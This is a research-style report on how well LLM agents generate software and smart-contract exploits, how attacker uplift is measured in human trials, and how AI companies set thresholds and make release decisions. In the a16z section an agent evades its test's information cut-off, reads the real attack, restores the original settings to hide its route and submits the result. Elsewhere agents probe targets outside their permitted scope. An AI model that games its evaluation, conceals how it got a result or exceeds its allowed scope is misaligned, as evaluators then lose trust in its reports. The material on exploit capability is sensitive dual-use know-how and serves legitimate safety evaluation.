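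*AutoEG* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) sets a stricter test. Its system must attack a running web application without seeing the source code and achieve a stated goal, such as reading a protected file or running a command. It receives the CVE description and the contents of the pages the entry links to. The test covered 104 flaws, each paired with one or more goals, for a total of 660 tasks. The system completed an average of 82% of the tasks across four models from 2024 and 2025, while the best competing system averaged 33%.

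This is a high score for working exploits, but AutoEG was given a lot of published attack material. Only five of the 104 entries had references written purely in prose. The rest linked to sample web requests, attack inputs or pieces of code, so AutoEG mostly had to assemble published fragments and adapt them to a particular website. Although this can save an attacker real effort, it is still reproduction of a known exploit.

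The scores also depend on how often a model refuses. AutoEG succeeded in 88% of tasks with DeepSeek-V3 and 72% with Claude 3.7, and Yang and colleagues attribute most of Claude's shortfall to refusals at an early stage. When Claude got past that stage, its results were similar to those of the other models.

### Contracts that somebody has already robbed

An agent given only a smart contract's address must find the flaw as well as exploit it. The usual test uses a previously attacked contract on a fork of the blockchain from before the attack.

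Gervais and Zhou (2025), in *AI Agent Smart Contract Exploit Generation*, tested a system called A1 on 36 attacks from 2021 to 2025. They gave it the addresses and block numbers for each attack and allowed five attempts per run to write a contract that ended with more money than it started with. They ran each of six models twice on every attack.

With up to 12 runs per case, at least one run succeeded in 26 of the 36 cases, including 17 (63%) of the 27 from an existing benchmark. An established tool that searches by trying many inputs succeeded in 37% of those 27. The best single model, o3-pro, succeeded in 39 of its 72 runs (54%), at an average cost of $3.59 per run.

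Memorization is a bigger concern here than in CVE-Genie's test. Of the 26 attacks that A1 reproduced, 23 had happened by June 2024, when o3-pro's training data ended, so that data may have included accounts of them. The simulated takings of $9.33 million are also less impressive than they sound, because one case accounts for $8.59 million and five brought in almost nothing.

Xiao, Killian and colleagues, in a project with Anthropic, ran a larger test that better guarded against models recalling known exploits. Their benchmark, SCONE-bench, contains 405 smart contracts that attackers exploited between 2020 and 2025. The agent received the contract's source code and some balance information, and had an hour to make a profit on a fork of the blockchain. Ten models each had eight attempts per contract, and together they exploited 207 contracts (51%).

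Together, the models exploited 19 of the 34 contracts (56%) that were attacked after their training data ended. Claude Opus 4.5 alone exploited 13 of the 20 attacked after June 2025. The score didn't fall on these newer attacks, as it should have if the models had mainly been remembering published ones. The newer attacks may have been easier, but this is still the best evidence from past incidents that an agent can find and exploit a flaw by itself.

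Both tests removed an obstacle by giving the agent a large starting balance. A1's agents had 100,000 coins of the chain's native currency, and SCONE-bench's had a million. A real attacker might have to take out a large temporary loan during the attack, although many blockchain services offer them. Every contract in these tests also had a flaw that somebody had already exploited for profit.

### When the agent can look up the attack

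An experiment at a16z crypto, the cryptocurrency arm of an American investment firm, shows how easily a test of discovery can become a test of reproduction. For *Can AI agents actually pull off DeFi exploits?*, Park and Gleason chose 20 past price-manipulation attacks on Ethereum. Many contracts calculate prices from balances on the blockchain, so an attacker with a large temporary loan can distort a price, trade on it and repay the loan. Recognising that a price can be distorted is often much easier than working out a profitable sequence of trades.

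Park and Gleason used an ordinary coding agent, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.4. They gave it a contract's address and a block number, and told it to find the price-manipulation flaw and write a proof-of-concept exploit (PoC). They did not tell it how the flaw worked. A PoC passed if it made more than $100 on the copy of the chain.

The agent passed in 10 of the 20 cases, but Park and Gleason found that it had been looking up the answers. They had given it access to an online service so that it could fetch source code, and it had also used the service to find transactions from after the chosen block. These included the real attack, which it used as a model for its own PoC.

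They then cut off all information from after that point and ran the test again. The agent passed in 2 of the 20 cases.

Most of what had looked like discovery was therefore reproduction. When the agent had access to the attack, it was doing roughly what TxRay does, and an oracle that measures only profit doesn't distinguish reproduction from discovery. To test discovery, an evaluator has to control what the agent can learn as well as check what it produces, and that control is hard to achieve. During one test in the closed environment, the agent found an indirect way to reach later blocks, read the real attack, restored the original settings and submitted a working PoC. Park and Gleason closed that route too.

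Next they gave the agent written guidance that they had derived from the 20 attacks and that covered every type of flaw in the test. Its score rose to 14. This is useful as an upper bound, but it isn't evidence that the agent can discover new exploits, since the guidance came from the answers. They left open whether the guidance would help with unfamiliar contracts.

In every failed case, the agent had correctly identified the flaw. Sometimes it missed a step that connected several parts of the attack. In other cases it had the right strategy but underestimated the profit and gave up. Park and Gleason had required a profit of $10,000, and the agent would decide that this was out of reach even where the real attack had caused more than $1 million in damage. When they lowered the requirement to $100, the agent persisted longer and succeeded more often. Some of the failures were therefore bad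 judgements about whether to continue, which a better model or a more insistent user might correct.

Peng and colleagues found a similar gap on newer attacks. They collected 22 incidents from after mid-February 2026, too recent to be in the training data of any model they tested. The best detection agent, which used Claude Opus 4.6, identified the flaw in 13 of the 20 gradable cases. Yet when five agents each had up to six hours per incident to produce a profitable exploit, all 110 attempts failed. The same setup had scored up to 61% on EVMbench's older, curated tasks.

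This is hard to reconcile with SCONE-bench, where Claude Opus 4.5, an older model, scored 13 out of 20. The two studies used different incidents, and their setups also differed in ways that could matter. SCONE-bench allowed eight attempts and supplied a million coins, while Peng's agents had to obtain the tokens they needed for the attack. Neither study tested which of these differences explains the gap. A single success rate for "AI agents against smart contracts" would mean very little without such details.

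*CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, June 2026) tests the newest models in these comparisons. The benchmark draws on 541 past attacks and restricts the agent's network access to approved services. In the detection task, the agent has to name the vulnerable function and the type of flaw. In the exploit task, it receives both, and its score is the average share of the original attacker's profit that it takes.

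| Model | Detection score | Exploit score, with the flaw's type and location given |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 17.7% | 17.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 32.5% | 43.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 37.5% | 43.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 30.9% | 37.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 33.8% | 42.3% |

The exploit scores should be compared with PoCo's rather than A1's, because the agent starts with the flaw's location. GPT-5.4 scores 43% here but passed only 10% of Park and Gleason's closed test, which used especially difficult cases and required it to find the flaw. The two tests are also scored differently, so the comparison is loose.

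GPT-5.2's successors more than doubled its score on both tasks within about six months of its release in December 2025. Developers have released stronger models since June 2026, so these figures probably understate what agents can do at the end of 2026. Park and Gleason also hadn't yet been able to test Claude Mythos Preview, whose effect on disclosures Mosk studied.

### Searching where nobody has found a flaw

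Xiao, Killian and colleagues also tested agents from the hardest starting point, contracts with no known vulnerabilities. On 3 October 2025 they ran agents with GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 2,849 recently created contracts of this kind. They chose contracts that were being traded, with public source code and at least $1,000 available on exchanges. Each agent had one attempt per contract, on a simulated copy of the blockchain.

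The agents found two new vulnerabilities and wrote exploits for them worth $3,694 in total. One contract had a function that was supposed only to calculate a user's rewards but also credited them. The other did not check who was entitled to withdraw certain fees.

Nobody had attacked these contracts before, so the agents had no earlier exploit to remember or look up. The flaws were also real. Somebody else rescued the money at risk from the first while the researchers were still arranging to do so. Four days after the agents found the second, an attacker independently used it to take about $1,000. These are only two cases, but in both, someone else soon rediscovered the flaw, which is the possibility Rescorla had asked about.

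GPT-5's share of the work cost $3,476 in API charges, which leaves a profit of $218 before anyone's time. The cost per discovery follows from a simple relation:

cost per discovery = cost per run ÷ (share of contracts with a flaw × success rate on those contracts).

Each run cost $1.22 on average, and two of the 2,849 runs succeeded, so each discovery cost $1,738. On a benchmark where every contract has a flaw and the agent exploits 65% of them, even eight runs per contract at the same price would cost about $15 per success. The agent could be equally capable in both settings, because almost all the extra money is spent on contracts where it finds nothing.

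A benchmark score therefore doesn't indicate whether searching for new flaws would be profitable. The search doesn't provide a success rate either, because nobody knows how many flaws the two agents missed.

The economics may also have changed quickly. Xiao, Killian and colleagues point out that an attacker could skip unpromising contracts, and that a successful exploit needed 70% fewer tokens (the units of text that AI companies charge for) after four generations of Claude models. Gervais and Zhou had modelled the same problem, assuming that one contract in a thousand has a flaw A1 can exploit. They estimated that attackers would profit once an exploit was worth about $6,000, while defenders, who earn rewards for reporting flaws, would need one worth about $60,000.

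### Forty exploits for a new flaw

In January 2026, Heelan's *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* described an experiment on ordinary software, QuickJS, which runs code written in JavaScript, the main programming language of web pages.

An agent that Heelan built with Claude Opus 4.5 found a previously unknown vulnerability in QuickJS. He then asked agents built on Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to write exploits for it in six scenarios, with different defences switched on and different goals, such as opening a shell or writing a file. The agents produced more than 40 distinct exploits. GPT-5.2 succeeded in all six scenarios and Opus 4.5 in four.

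Most of the scenarios took less than an hour, and a full run with Opus 4.5 cost about $30. In the hardest one, GPT-5.2 had to write a file while the program ran under several modern protections, which took just over three hours. The successful run cost about $50, or closer to $150 including the parallel runs.

The hardest scenario included ASLR and DEP, the two defences that AEG and Mayhem had left out. In some scenarios, the agents also could not assume a particular starting heap layout.

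Because the flaw was new, the agents couldn't have remembered or looked up an exploit for it. But the exploit-writing agents didn't have to discover the flaw. They started from the information that QuickJS had a flaw they could use, much as PoCo starts from an auditor's finding. Together, Heelan's discovery agent and his exploit-writing agents covered the whole route from unexamined code to working exploit, on one target that an expert had chosen.

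Heelan cautions that QuickJS, though a real program, has roughly a tenth as much code as the equivalent parts of Chrome and Firefox and is at least ten times less complex. He thinks models will probably manage those too, now or soon, but that nobody can be sure until somebody spends the money to try. He also notes that the exploits used known gaps in the protections, as human exploit writers usually do, rather than defeating any of them in a new, general way. The combinations were new, though, and he had never seen the solution to the hardest scenario written down.

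His main conclusion is that organisations should prepare for exploit writing to become an industrial process, limited by how much computation a group can buy rather than how many hackers it employs. This becomes possible when an agent can search for a solution without human help and an automatic check can confirm that it has succeeded. In his experiment, harder scenarios took more tokens, but the agents kept finding solutions until his budget ran out.

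Heelan is more cautious about the rest of an intrusion. An agent can fail a thousand times on a private copy of QuickJS and lose only money, whereas one mistake inside somebody else's network may alert the defenders and end the attack. He says his experiments provide less information about those tasks, although he would be surprised if they proved impossible to automate.

He also thinks the usual evaluations, which rely on hacking puzzles, artificial examples and old vulnerabilities, reveal little about whether a model can find and exploit new flaws in well-defended software. He urges AI companies and government AI security institutes to run their models against real, difficult targets such as Firefox and the Linux kernel, with a very large budget, and to publish how much they spent and how many exploits they got, even if they got none. Failure after billions of tokens would be evidence of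 a limit, but after one cheap attempt it might only mean that the agent had stopped too soon, as GPT-5.4 did when $10,000 looked out of reach.

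## What uplift means and how it is measured

Heelan's agents wrote more than 40 exploits for QuickJS, but that count doesn't measure how much the agents would help an attacker who could already write such exploits, or one who couldn't. To measure that, an evaluator has to compare how well the same kind of attacker does with and without the agents.

### Subtracting the baseline

For a given actor and task, uplift is a difference:

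uplift = result with the system − result at baseline.

The baseline is what the actor could do without the tested system, using the best other means available. Those means may include a published proof of concept, ordinary software tools, hired help or an older AI model. A system's uplift therefore depends on the actor, the task, the baseline and the kind of result the evaluator chooses to count.

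Suppose an experienced analyst and a beginner each receive the record of the twenty voucher refunds and try to write a PoC that works on a private copy of the chain. The figures in this table are invented.

| Result | Analyst alone | Analyst with agent | Beginner alone | Beginner with agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 95% | 97% | 0% | 60% |
| Time to a working PoC | 5 hours | 1 hour | never | 3 hours |
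| Attacks analysed in a week | 8 | 40 | 0 | 10 |

The agent barely raises the analyst's success rate but greatly raises the beginner's. However, it also lets the analyst work five times as fast and complete five times as many attacks, which might matter more to everyone else. The beginner's time saving can't be calculated because there is no baseline time to compare against.

Required skill is a separate measure: the lowest skill level at which people usually succeed. Estimating it means testing people at several levels. Cost matters even if nobody becomes more skilful, because a cheaper attack can be profitable against a smart contract that holds less money.

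A test that records only success or failure can miss how many targets a model attacked. In one SCONE-bench case, GPT-5 took $1.12 million in simulated money and Claude Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million. Both runs counted as successes, but Xiao, Killian and colleagues explain that Opus attacked many more of the places where the same flaw could be used, which is why they prefer to count dollars. However, a few contracts can dominate a dollar total. Two accounted for 92% of the value that the models took from the newer part of the benchmark.

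Organisations don't agree on what "uplift" means. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) contrasts a broad definition from the research organisation RAND, which covers any improvement in human performance from access to AI, with one from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) that concerns bad actors carrying out harmful tasks. It also notes that OpenAI has used the word for changes between successive model versions, with no people involved. Although the word suggests improvement, measured uplift can be negative, for example when an agent's confident but wrong explanation misleads an analyst.

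### Capability, autonomy and harm

A system's capability is what it can do under stated conditions. Autonomous success is one kind of capability, in which the system finishes the task without human help. Neither measures uplift, because neither involves a baseline.

Xiao, Killian and colleagues conclude that AI agents could have carried out more than half of 2025's blockchain exploits autonomously. This is an important finding about capability. But the benchmark includes only contracts that real attackers had already exploited, and those attackers presumably had most of the skill they needed, so it is unclear what the agents would add for them. The agents might add a great deal for less skilled people, but the experiment didn't include any such people.

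Harm is further removed still. A simple model multiplies four quantities:

expected harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

In an invented example, 100 attackers each make ten attempts a year, succeed 2% of the time and do $50,000 of damage with each success, causing $1 million of harm a year in total. If an AI system doubles their chance of success, the harm doubles to $2 million. If it also attracts 200 newcomers who each do as much damage, the harm rises to $6 million. If defenders then use the same system to repair flaws, and the chance of success falls to 1%, the harm drops to $1.5 million. A trial with volunteers measures only one of these factors. It can estimate the chance of success, but not how many people would take up crime because it had become easier, or how quickly defenders would respond.

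### A calculation from TxRay's figures

TxRay's published results provide real numbers for the subtraction, but only as an illustration, because the tests were not designed to measure uplift.

Consider someone who wants a working PoC for one of the past attacks in the historical test. TxRay produced 105. For those same 105 attacks, the volunteer collection DeFiHackLabs already offered 103 that ran, so

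gain in availability = 105 − 103 = 2.

Even two is an upper limit, since a competent programmer might have repaired the two broken PoCs or found others elsewhere.

The comparison leaves out the nine attacks that TxRay missed or explained wrongly. Including them would not change the answer of two, because uplift compares what people can do with and without the system while keeping everything else they have, and the collection already has a PoC for each of the nine. Someone who relied on TxRay alone might have ended up with fewer working PoCs, but there is no reason to give up the collection.

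This baseline took time to build, and there may be no public PoC in the first hour after an attack, so the live test is a better place to look for a gain in speed. Of the 13 attacks that an expert also explained, TxRay was first with a correct explanation in eight. Wang and colleagues report a median lead of 192 minutes for these eight, but the two middle leads in their table are 145 and 192 minutes, which gives a median of 168.5.

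Whichever figure is used, it covers only the eight attacks for which TxRay gave the first correct explanation. Someone who waited for the first correct explanation from either source would have saved no time on the other five. Counting those as zeros, the median saving across all 13 attacks is 89 minutes. That saving depends on the person being able to recognise a correct explanation, because in two of the ten cases where TxRay finished first, it was wrong or had missed the attack.

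TxRay's lead is also measured against an expert's explanation rather than a working exploit. Its PoC was ready first in all eight cases, once by only six minutes, but Wang and colleagues did not record when anyone else had a PoC.

Neither the two extra PoCs nor the 192 minutes measures what attackers gain, because the tests included no attackers and the baselines were a volunteer collection and a thread of public posts. Skilled thieves who understand an attack have good reason not to post about it, so they could be much faster unaided than the public baseline. Beginners could be much slower, because they may not be able to use a PoC they have downloaded.

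To profit, a thief would also need another contract that has the same flaw and still holds money, and might have to adapt the PoC first. Without such a contract, a three-hour lead is worth nothing, but it could be worth millions in a case like Balancer, where similar contracts stayed exposed for hours.

For a direct measurement, an evaluator would have to give people of known skill the same seed transaction and everything else that was public at that hour, then randomly assign the agent to half of them. The evaluator would then count how many in each half had a working PoC on a private copy of the chain after an hour, a day and a week. The human trials described below tested people on break-ins to ordinary computers and networks, and none started from a seed transaction.

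### Trials with people

In a randomised controlled trial, researchers randomly choose which participants receive the AI system. The groups with and without the system should otherwise be alike on average, so a large enough difference in their results is evidence that the system caused it.

The UK AISI commissioned such a trial from RAND because little was known about how AI affects attackers below expert level. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, in which 157 participants attempted three complete attack chains between September 2025 and January 2026. The challenges covered network operations, breaking into operating systems, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Half the participants could use AI models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and half could not.

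Most of the differences were not statistically significant, meaning chance could plausibly have produced them. On the easiest chain, AI access raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among participants with a technical background. Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI. Novices gained most on the opening questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift and suggest that the AI gave people some basic skills, or the motivation to carry on.

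The trial can't rule out an 18-point gain, which would be worrying if it were real. If the 157 people had been split evenly across two skill levels and two conditions, each group would have had about 39 members, and the margin of error on a difference between groups could have been as much as 22 points either way. A trial of this size could easily miss a moderate effect among novices, though it can detect a very large one.

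The results for speed are harder to interpret. Among participants who finished a challenge, novices were 2.2 times as fast with AI and technical participants 1.4 times as fast, but these differences weren't significant either. The comparison also leaves out everyone who didn't finish. If AI helps weaker participants finish, those who finished with AI and those who finished without it will differ in skill.

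Yu, Zhang and colleagues found much larger effects in *Beyond Automation* (2026). They recruited 40 people for a penetration test, an authorised attack on a network to find its weaknesses, and put them in 20 pairs matched mainly on penetration-testing experience. One member of each pair, chosen at random, could use Claude Code, a coding agent, running the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Everyone had eight hours and an identical copy of the network. Experts then scored each valid finding from 1 point, for information with no demonstrated harm, to 8 points, for complete control of a target. The researchers also ran the agent once on its own.

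| Result | People alone | People with the agent | Agent alone (one run) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 26.75 | 65.95 | 76 |
| Mean number of valid findings | 5.6 | 15.3 | 22 |
| Obtained a finding inside the internal network | 3 of 20 | 13 of 20 | no |
| Tested something outside the permitted scope | 2 of 20 | 15 of 20 | yes |

The person with the agent scored higher in 18 of the 20 pairs. If the agent made no difference, a result this lopsided would occur less than once in a thousand trials. This meets the strict standard in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, which calls for a probability below five in a thousand to claim a new causal effect.

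The last column shows why autonomous success is a poor measure of uplift. The agent on its own scored higher than the average person using it, but it never got into the internal network, while most of the people using it did. About 31% of the participants' 1,131 interventions came at the stage of extending an attack after an initial break-in, so this may be where they contributed most. The agent was run on its own only once, though, and a second run might have gone differently.

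The highest score, 158, came from a participant without the agent, while the best score with the agent was 135. The group without the agent also made 16 findings that nobody with the agent made, including 11 in the two most serious categories.

People using the agent also made 505 attempts on targets outside the permitted scope, compared with 8 by people working alone, although four participants accounted for most of them. For a professional tester, this is a serious fault. A criminal has no permitted scope, but stray activity could still alert a defender, as Heelan warned.

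The two trials don't necessarily conflict. RAND's participants used AI mostly as a chatbot, while Yu's had an agent that could run commands itself. RAND counted only completed attack chains, so a participant who finished most of a chain scored nothing on that measure, whereas Yu and colleagues gave credit for partial progress. Refusals may also have mattered. Half of the RAND participants with AI had a model refuse a request, while Yu and colleagues chose a model that seldom interrupted authorised testing. The participants also differed, and we can't tell from either trial how much each of these differences mattered.

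It is also unclear who gains most. RAND's estimates were larger for novices, but a three-day hacking contest run by the training company Hack The Box suggested the opposite. *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that experienced teams using AI agents were much more productive than human-only teams, while less skilled teams did worse. The contest compared 120 teams that used agents with 958 that did not. The sample is large, but teams were not randomly assigned to use agents, so those that did may differ from the others in many ways.

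### Results that age in months

RAND published its trial on 28 May 2026. Four weeks later, some of the same researchers published a second study whose results made the first look out of date. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code with Claude Sonnet and Opus 4.6. It solved each one in under an hour, including those that almost no participant had completed in eight hours with a 2025 chatbot. The total cost was less than $20. The prompts contained no real hacking knowledge, and the human supervisors did little except deal with programs that had stopped responding.

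Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code could now solve these challenges. That is probably right, given how little the supervisors contributed, but it is an inference from autonomous success, because no novices took part. A novice might give up too early or misread the output, or might get further than the agent would alone, as happened in Yu's trial. The challenges also had no defenders watching for an attack, and Sperisen and colleagues think future tests will need them.

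One AI model used progress that a different model had made earlier on the same target, so its run took less time and money. An evaluator who doesn't reset the target between runs could credit the later model with the earlier one's work.

AI is improving so quickly that any trial is hard to interpret. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in February 2026 the UK AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks leading models could complete with 80% reliability had been doubling every 4.7 months, and that newer models then beat the projection. Task length is measured by how long human experts take. At the estimated rate, it would have grown by about 80% in the four months between the end of RAND's trial and its publication.

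Control groups are also becoming harder to keep away from AI. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risks, warns that people assigned to work without AI may encounter it anyway through search engines that now include AI-generated answers. They may also use a commercial model after hours, especially if the trial pays a bonus for success. Either would make the uplift look smaller than it is. Researchers can block some websites, but a control group cut off from every form of AI is increasingly unlike people working under ordinary conditions.

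### From evidence to company thresholds

AI companies publish frameworks that set out which capabilities would make them add safeguards or delay a release. A company that based a threshold on uplift would have to state who is being helped, to do what, compared with which baseline, and by how much.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's threshold that answers the first three of these. A model reaches it by giving "material uplift" beyond what public research and tools offer, enabling a moderately skilled person to find valuable new vulnerabilities and automate their exploitation. The company gives the example of someone with an undergraduate's understanding of the field. The evaluation points out that the framework doesn't define "material", so it is unclear whether RAND's 18 points for novices would count.

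OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) rates a model's cyber capability High if the model removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations, for instance by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice. It rates the capability Critical if the model can either find and exploit zero-days of all severity levels in many well-defended critical systems "without human intervention", or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

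The Critical rating is thus a threshold for autonomous success, and a company can test for it without recruiting novices. The same framework's High threshold for biological and chemical weapons, by contrast, is an uplift threshold, which a model meets if it gives novices meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021. For cyber-offence, OpenAI applies a baseline at an earlier stage, when it decides which risks to track fully. These risks must be "net new", meaning that the same actor couldn't have caused the harm on the same scale or at the same cost with existing tools, and the framework again gives 2021 as an example of the baseline date.

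In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced the first model that the company had rated Critical. It cited evidence from benchmarks and expert-led assessments but mentioned no trial comparing people with and without the model. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can develop exploits for known vulnerabilities. OpenAI was concerned that the model might have seen some of the answers, so it built a new test set from 20 serious flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, all disclosed between June and August. While working on these, Astra found two more flaws that nobody had reported and used them in an exploit. In the expert-led tests, it broke out of a well-defended browser and ran commands on the underlying computer.

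This is the right kind of evidence for a threshold about autonomy, and it is much stronger than success on old flaws would have been. But it doesn't measure how much Astra helps a particular attacker. OpenAI ran the benchmark tests with access that ordinary users don't get, so the results show what the model can do with fewer restrictions. RAND's trial measured what people got from models that sometimes refused. A company needs the first kind of result to decide how strong its safeguards should be, and something like the second to find out whether they work.

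OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) adds that such evaluations give only a lower bound on capability, because better prompting, longer runs or further training might bring out more. In its biological tests, OpenAI also counts refusals as successes to get a cautious upper estimate. On one test of practical laboratory knowledge, this raised Astra's score from 63% to 90%, past OpenAI's warning level of 80%.

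These thresholds may soon change. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework, although in September OpenAI still judged Astra by the two conditions from 2025. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* describes cyber-offence risk in terms closer to uplift, as the possibility that a model significantly lowers the barriers to entry for malicious actors or significantly increases the impact they could have. In the simple model of harm, the first raises the number of attackers and the second raises the damage from each successful attack.

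Anthropic moved away from fixed capability levels when it substantially revised its policy in February 2026. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original policy defined these levels, set required safeguards for each, and committed the company to pause if it couldn't put the safeguards in place in time. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July has chapters on a safety roadmap and on risk reports with external review, and puts its notes on the old safety levels in an appendix. A risk report lets its writers weigh several kinds of evidence, whereas a threshold allows only yes or no, but it also relies more on their judgement.

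### Marginal risk and a moving baseline

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) made an influential case for baselines. It argued that critics should assess the marginal risk of an AI model that anyone can download, meaning the risk it adds to what people could already do with existing technology such as a search engine. An alarming answer from a model is weak evidence of danger if people can easily find the same answer by searching.

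Ollmann used much the same reasoning in 2008, when he doubted that attackers needed a patch-based exploit generator because skilled people were already fast enough. The reasoning is sound, and it makes some impressive results look smaller, such as TxRay's 92%, which amounts to a gain of two PoCs.

Marginal assessments can miss the cumulative effect of successive releases. Suppose 10% of novices can complete some attack without AI, and companies agree never to release a model that raises that share by more than five percentage points over the best tools already available. Ten successive models could each be correctly assessed as meeting this limit, yet together raise the share to 60%, a total increase that nobody would have approved.

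Almost no one could complete the harder challenges in RAND's trial with the chatbots of 2025, but a public agent had solved them all by April 2026. If RAND repeated the trial with a still newer model and let the control group use that agent, it might well find no uplift, because both groups would solve everything. That finding would be accurate, but it would hide that attacks once beyond most people had become cheap and easy.

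OpenAI's use of 2021 as a reference date avoids this drift because a fixed baseline measures the total gain since then. But almost any competent model would now show a large gain over the tools of 2021, even if withholding it would protect nobody because it adds nothing to what attackers can download for free.

The two baselines suit different decisions. A company deciding whether to release a model needs to know what it adds to the tools attackers can obtain today, excluding models that only approved users can access. A government deciding how much to spend on defence needs to know the total uplift since a fixed date, because attackers will use whatever is available, regardless of which release provided the uplift.

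The current baseline can also mislead companies about their shared responsibility. If three companies are about to release equally capable models, each can truthfully say that its release will add little, because attackers could use one of the other two. All three may then go ahead, although holding back together would have made a large difference. Marginal risk therefore gives the wrong answer for companies or governments that could reach an agreement, although it gives the right one for a company that can't influence the others.

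Company thresholds rarely specify which baseline applies. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* criticizes many of them for referring to an increase in what people can do without specifying whether those people already have AI. One remedy is to test three groups instead of two: people with no AI, people with the best public system, and people with the new one. A single trial would then measure both the total and the marginal gain. It would need 50% more people than a two-group trial with groups of the same size, and the figures for the best public system would be out of date as soon as somebody released a better one.

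## Release decisions for LLM exploit systems and capable models

A company that owns an AI model can decide who uses it. Most researchers who build exploit systems rent someone else's model, so they control only the software they write around it and their results. The voucher contract illustrates the five things that "releasing" such work can mean.

| What is released | What a defender gains | What an attacker gains |
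|---|---|---|
| A finding (refunds round up) | Enough to plan a repair or warn users | A place to look, with the exploit still to write |
| One exploit (the twenty refunds as working code) | Proof that the flaw is serious and a test for the repair | An attack to adapt to any other contract with the same mistake |
| A set of exploits | A benchmark for detection tools | Worked examples of many kinds of attack |
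| The agent software | A way to test new contracts before launch | A way to make exploits that nobody has published |
| Access to the model | Help with finding and repairing flaws | Help with finding and exploiting them, within the provider's limits |

Nobody can withdraw the first four once other people have copied them, but a provider that runs the model on its own computers can watch for misuse and cut off a customer's access. Heelan mentions a report by Anthropic that a Chinese hacking team had used the company's API to orchestrate attacks. If the team had downloaded a model and run it privately, Anthropic would have had no requests to examine.

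The table isn't in order of danger. A single exploit can do more immediate damage than an agent if the flaw is still open and the contract holds a lot of money. An agent matters more over time, because people can keep making new exploits with it. A large set of exploits can also be used as training data. Wang and colleagues suggest training security models on theirs, but a developer could use the same examples to make a model better at attacking.

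### What researchers released

Heelan published nearly everything from his QuickJS experiment: the code to rerun it, a technical write-up, the raw data the agents produced, and explanations of the most notable exploits. He wants other researchers to choose an interesting exploitation problem, spend as many tokens on it as they can afford and report the results, and he hopes his code will help. His post doesn't discuss what attackers might do with the material. It also doesn't mention whether QuickJS users had a fixed version by then, which matters because the flaw was new.

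Xiao, Killian and colleagues did discuss misuse. They released the SCONE-bench benchmark and promised the full harness, the software that runs and tests the agent, "in the coming weeks". The Block's *AI agents pose immediate threat to smart contract security, Anthropic says* described even the benchmark as a planned release. The two parts carry different risks because the benchmark is derived from DeFiHackLabs, which already publishes an exploit script for each attack, whereas the harness would let people point an agent at new contracts.

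They acknowledged the dual-use concern but argued that attackers "already have strong financial incentives to build these tools independently", while defenders need them to test contracts before thieves do. Attackers do have that incentive, but it doesn't show how many of them could build a good agent, or how soon. The argument is much stronger for releasing the benchmark than for releasing the harness.

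They also published exploit code for the two new flaws their agents had found. They had first tried to warn the developers. For one flaw, they used contact details in the source code, got no reply and began arranging a rescue with SEAL, a security group. For the other, they found no way to reach anyone. By the time they published, other people had already rescued or stolen the money, so withholding the code would have done little to protect it. Other contracts may still contain the same mistakes, however.

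Andersson and colleagues put PoCo's results and dataset online and printed the agent's full instructions in their paper. The dataset links each of the 23 audit findings to the developers' patch, and ten of the findings had come without a PoC. The researchers restricted the agent to a list of approved commands, none of which could send a transaction to a real blockchain, and ran its code in an isolated container. These are sensible precautions against unexpected behaviour by the agent, but a user who rebuilt the system could leave them out.

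Xiao, Wang and colleagues wrote in *Prompt to Pwn* that they would open-source their code, prompts and raw data once a venue accepted the paper. But when Andersson and colleagues wanted to compare PoCo with that system and with A1, neither was public, and their authors didn't provide access on request. A third system, Quimera, was open source, but Andersson and colleagues couldn't get it to run, even after reading its documentation and asking for help.

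In the first version of the TxRay paper, Wang and colleagues discuss misuse in one sentence, calling automated reproduction "a double-edged sword" that could speed up both researchers and attackers. The paper also describes a collection of 196 past attacks on nine blockchains, with each attack packaged as a small project containing a single exploit file and a command for running it. The paper says each incident "is distributed" in this form, but that wording doesn't establish that outsiders could download the collection.

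Releasing TxRay's exploit collection would probably add less than its size suggests. At least 137 of the 196 attacks came from DeFiHackLabs, which already had proof-of-concept exploits for them, so the collection could supply a first public exploit for at most 59. TxRay's versions of the attacks that already had public exploits might still be useful to an attacker, because they are usually cleaner and come with automatic tests.

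Keeping code private makes it harder for other researchers to check a result. Wang and colleagues said they compared TxRay with APE and STING only on old attacks because of the lack of public code. But four of TxRay's six authors had also co-written the APE paper, so the lack of public code doesn't by itself explain why they couldn't run APE on newer attacks.

Conferences are now pressing authors to share more. USENIX Security, which published both APE and STING in 2023, requires authors for its 2026 meeting to make their code and data available to reviewers. Those who can't must address this in an open science appendix. Authors can still withhold a dangerous program, but it is harder to do so without comment.

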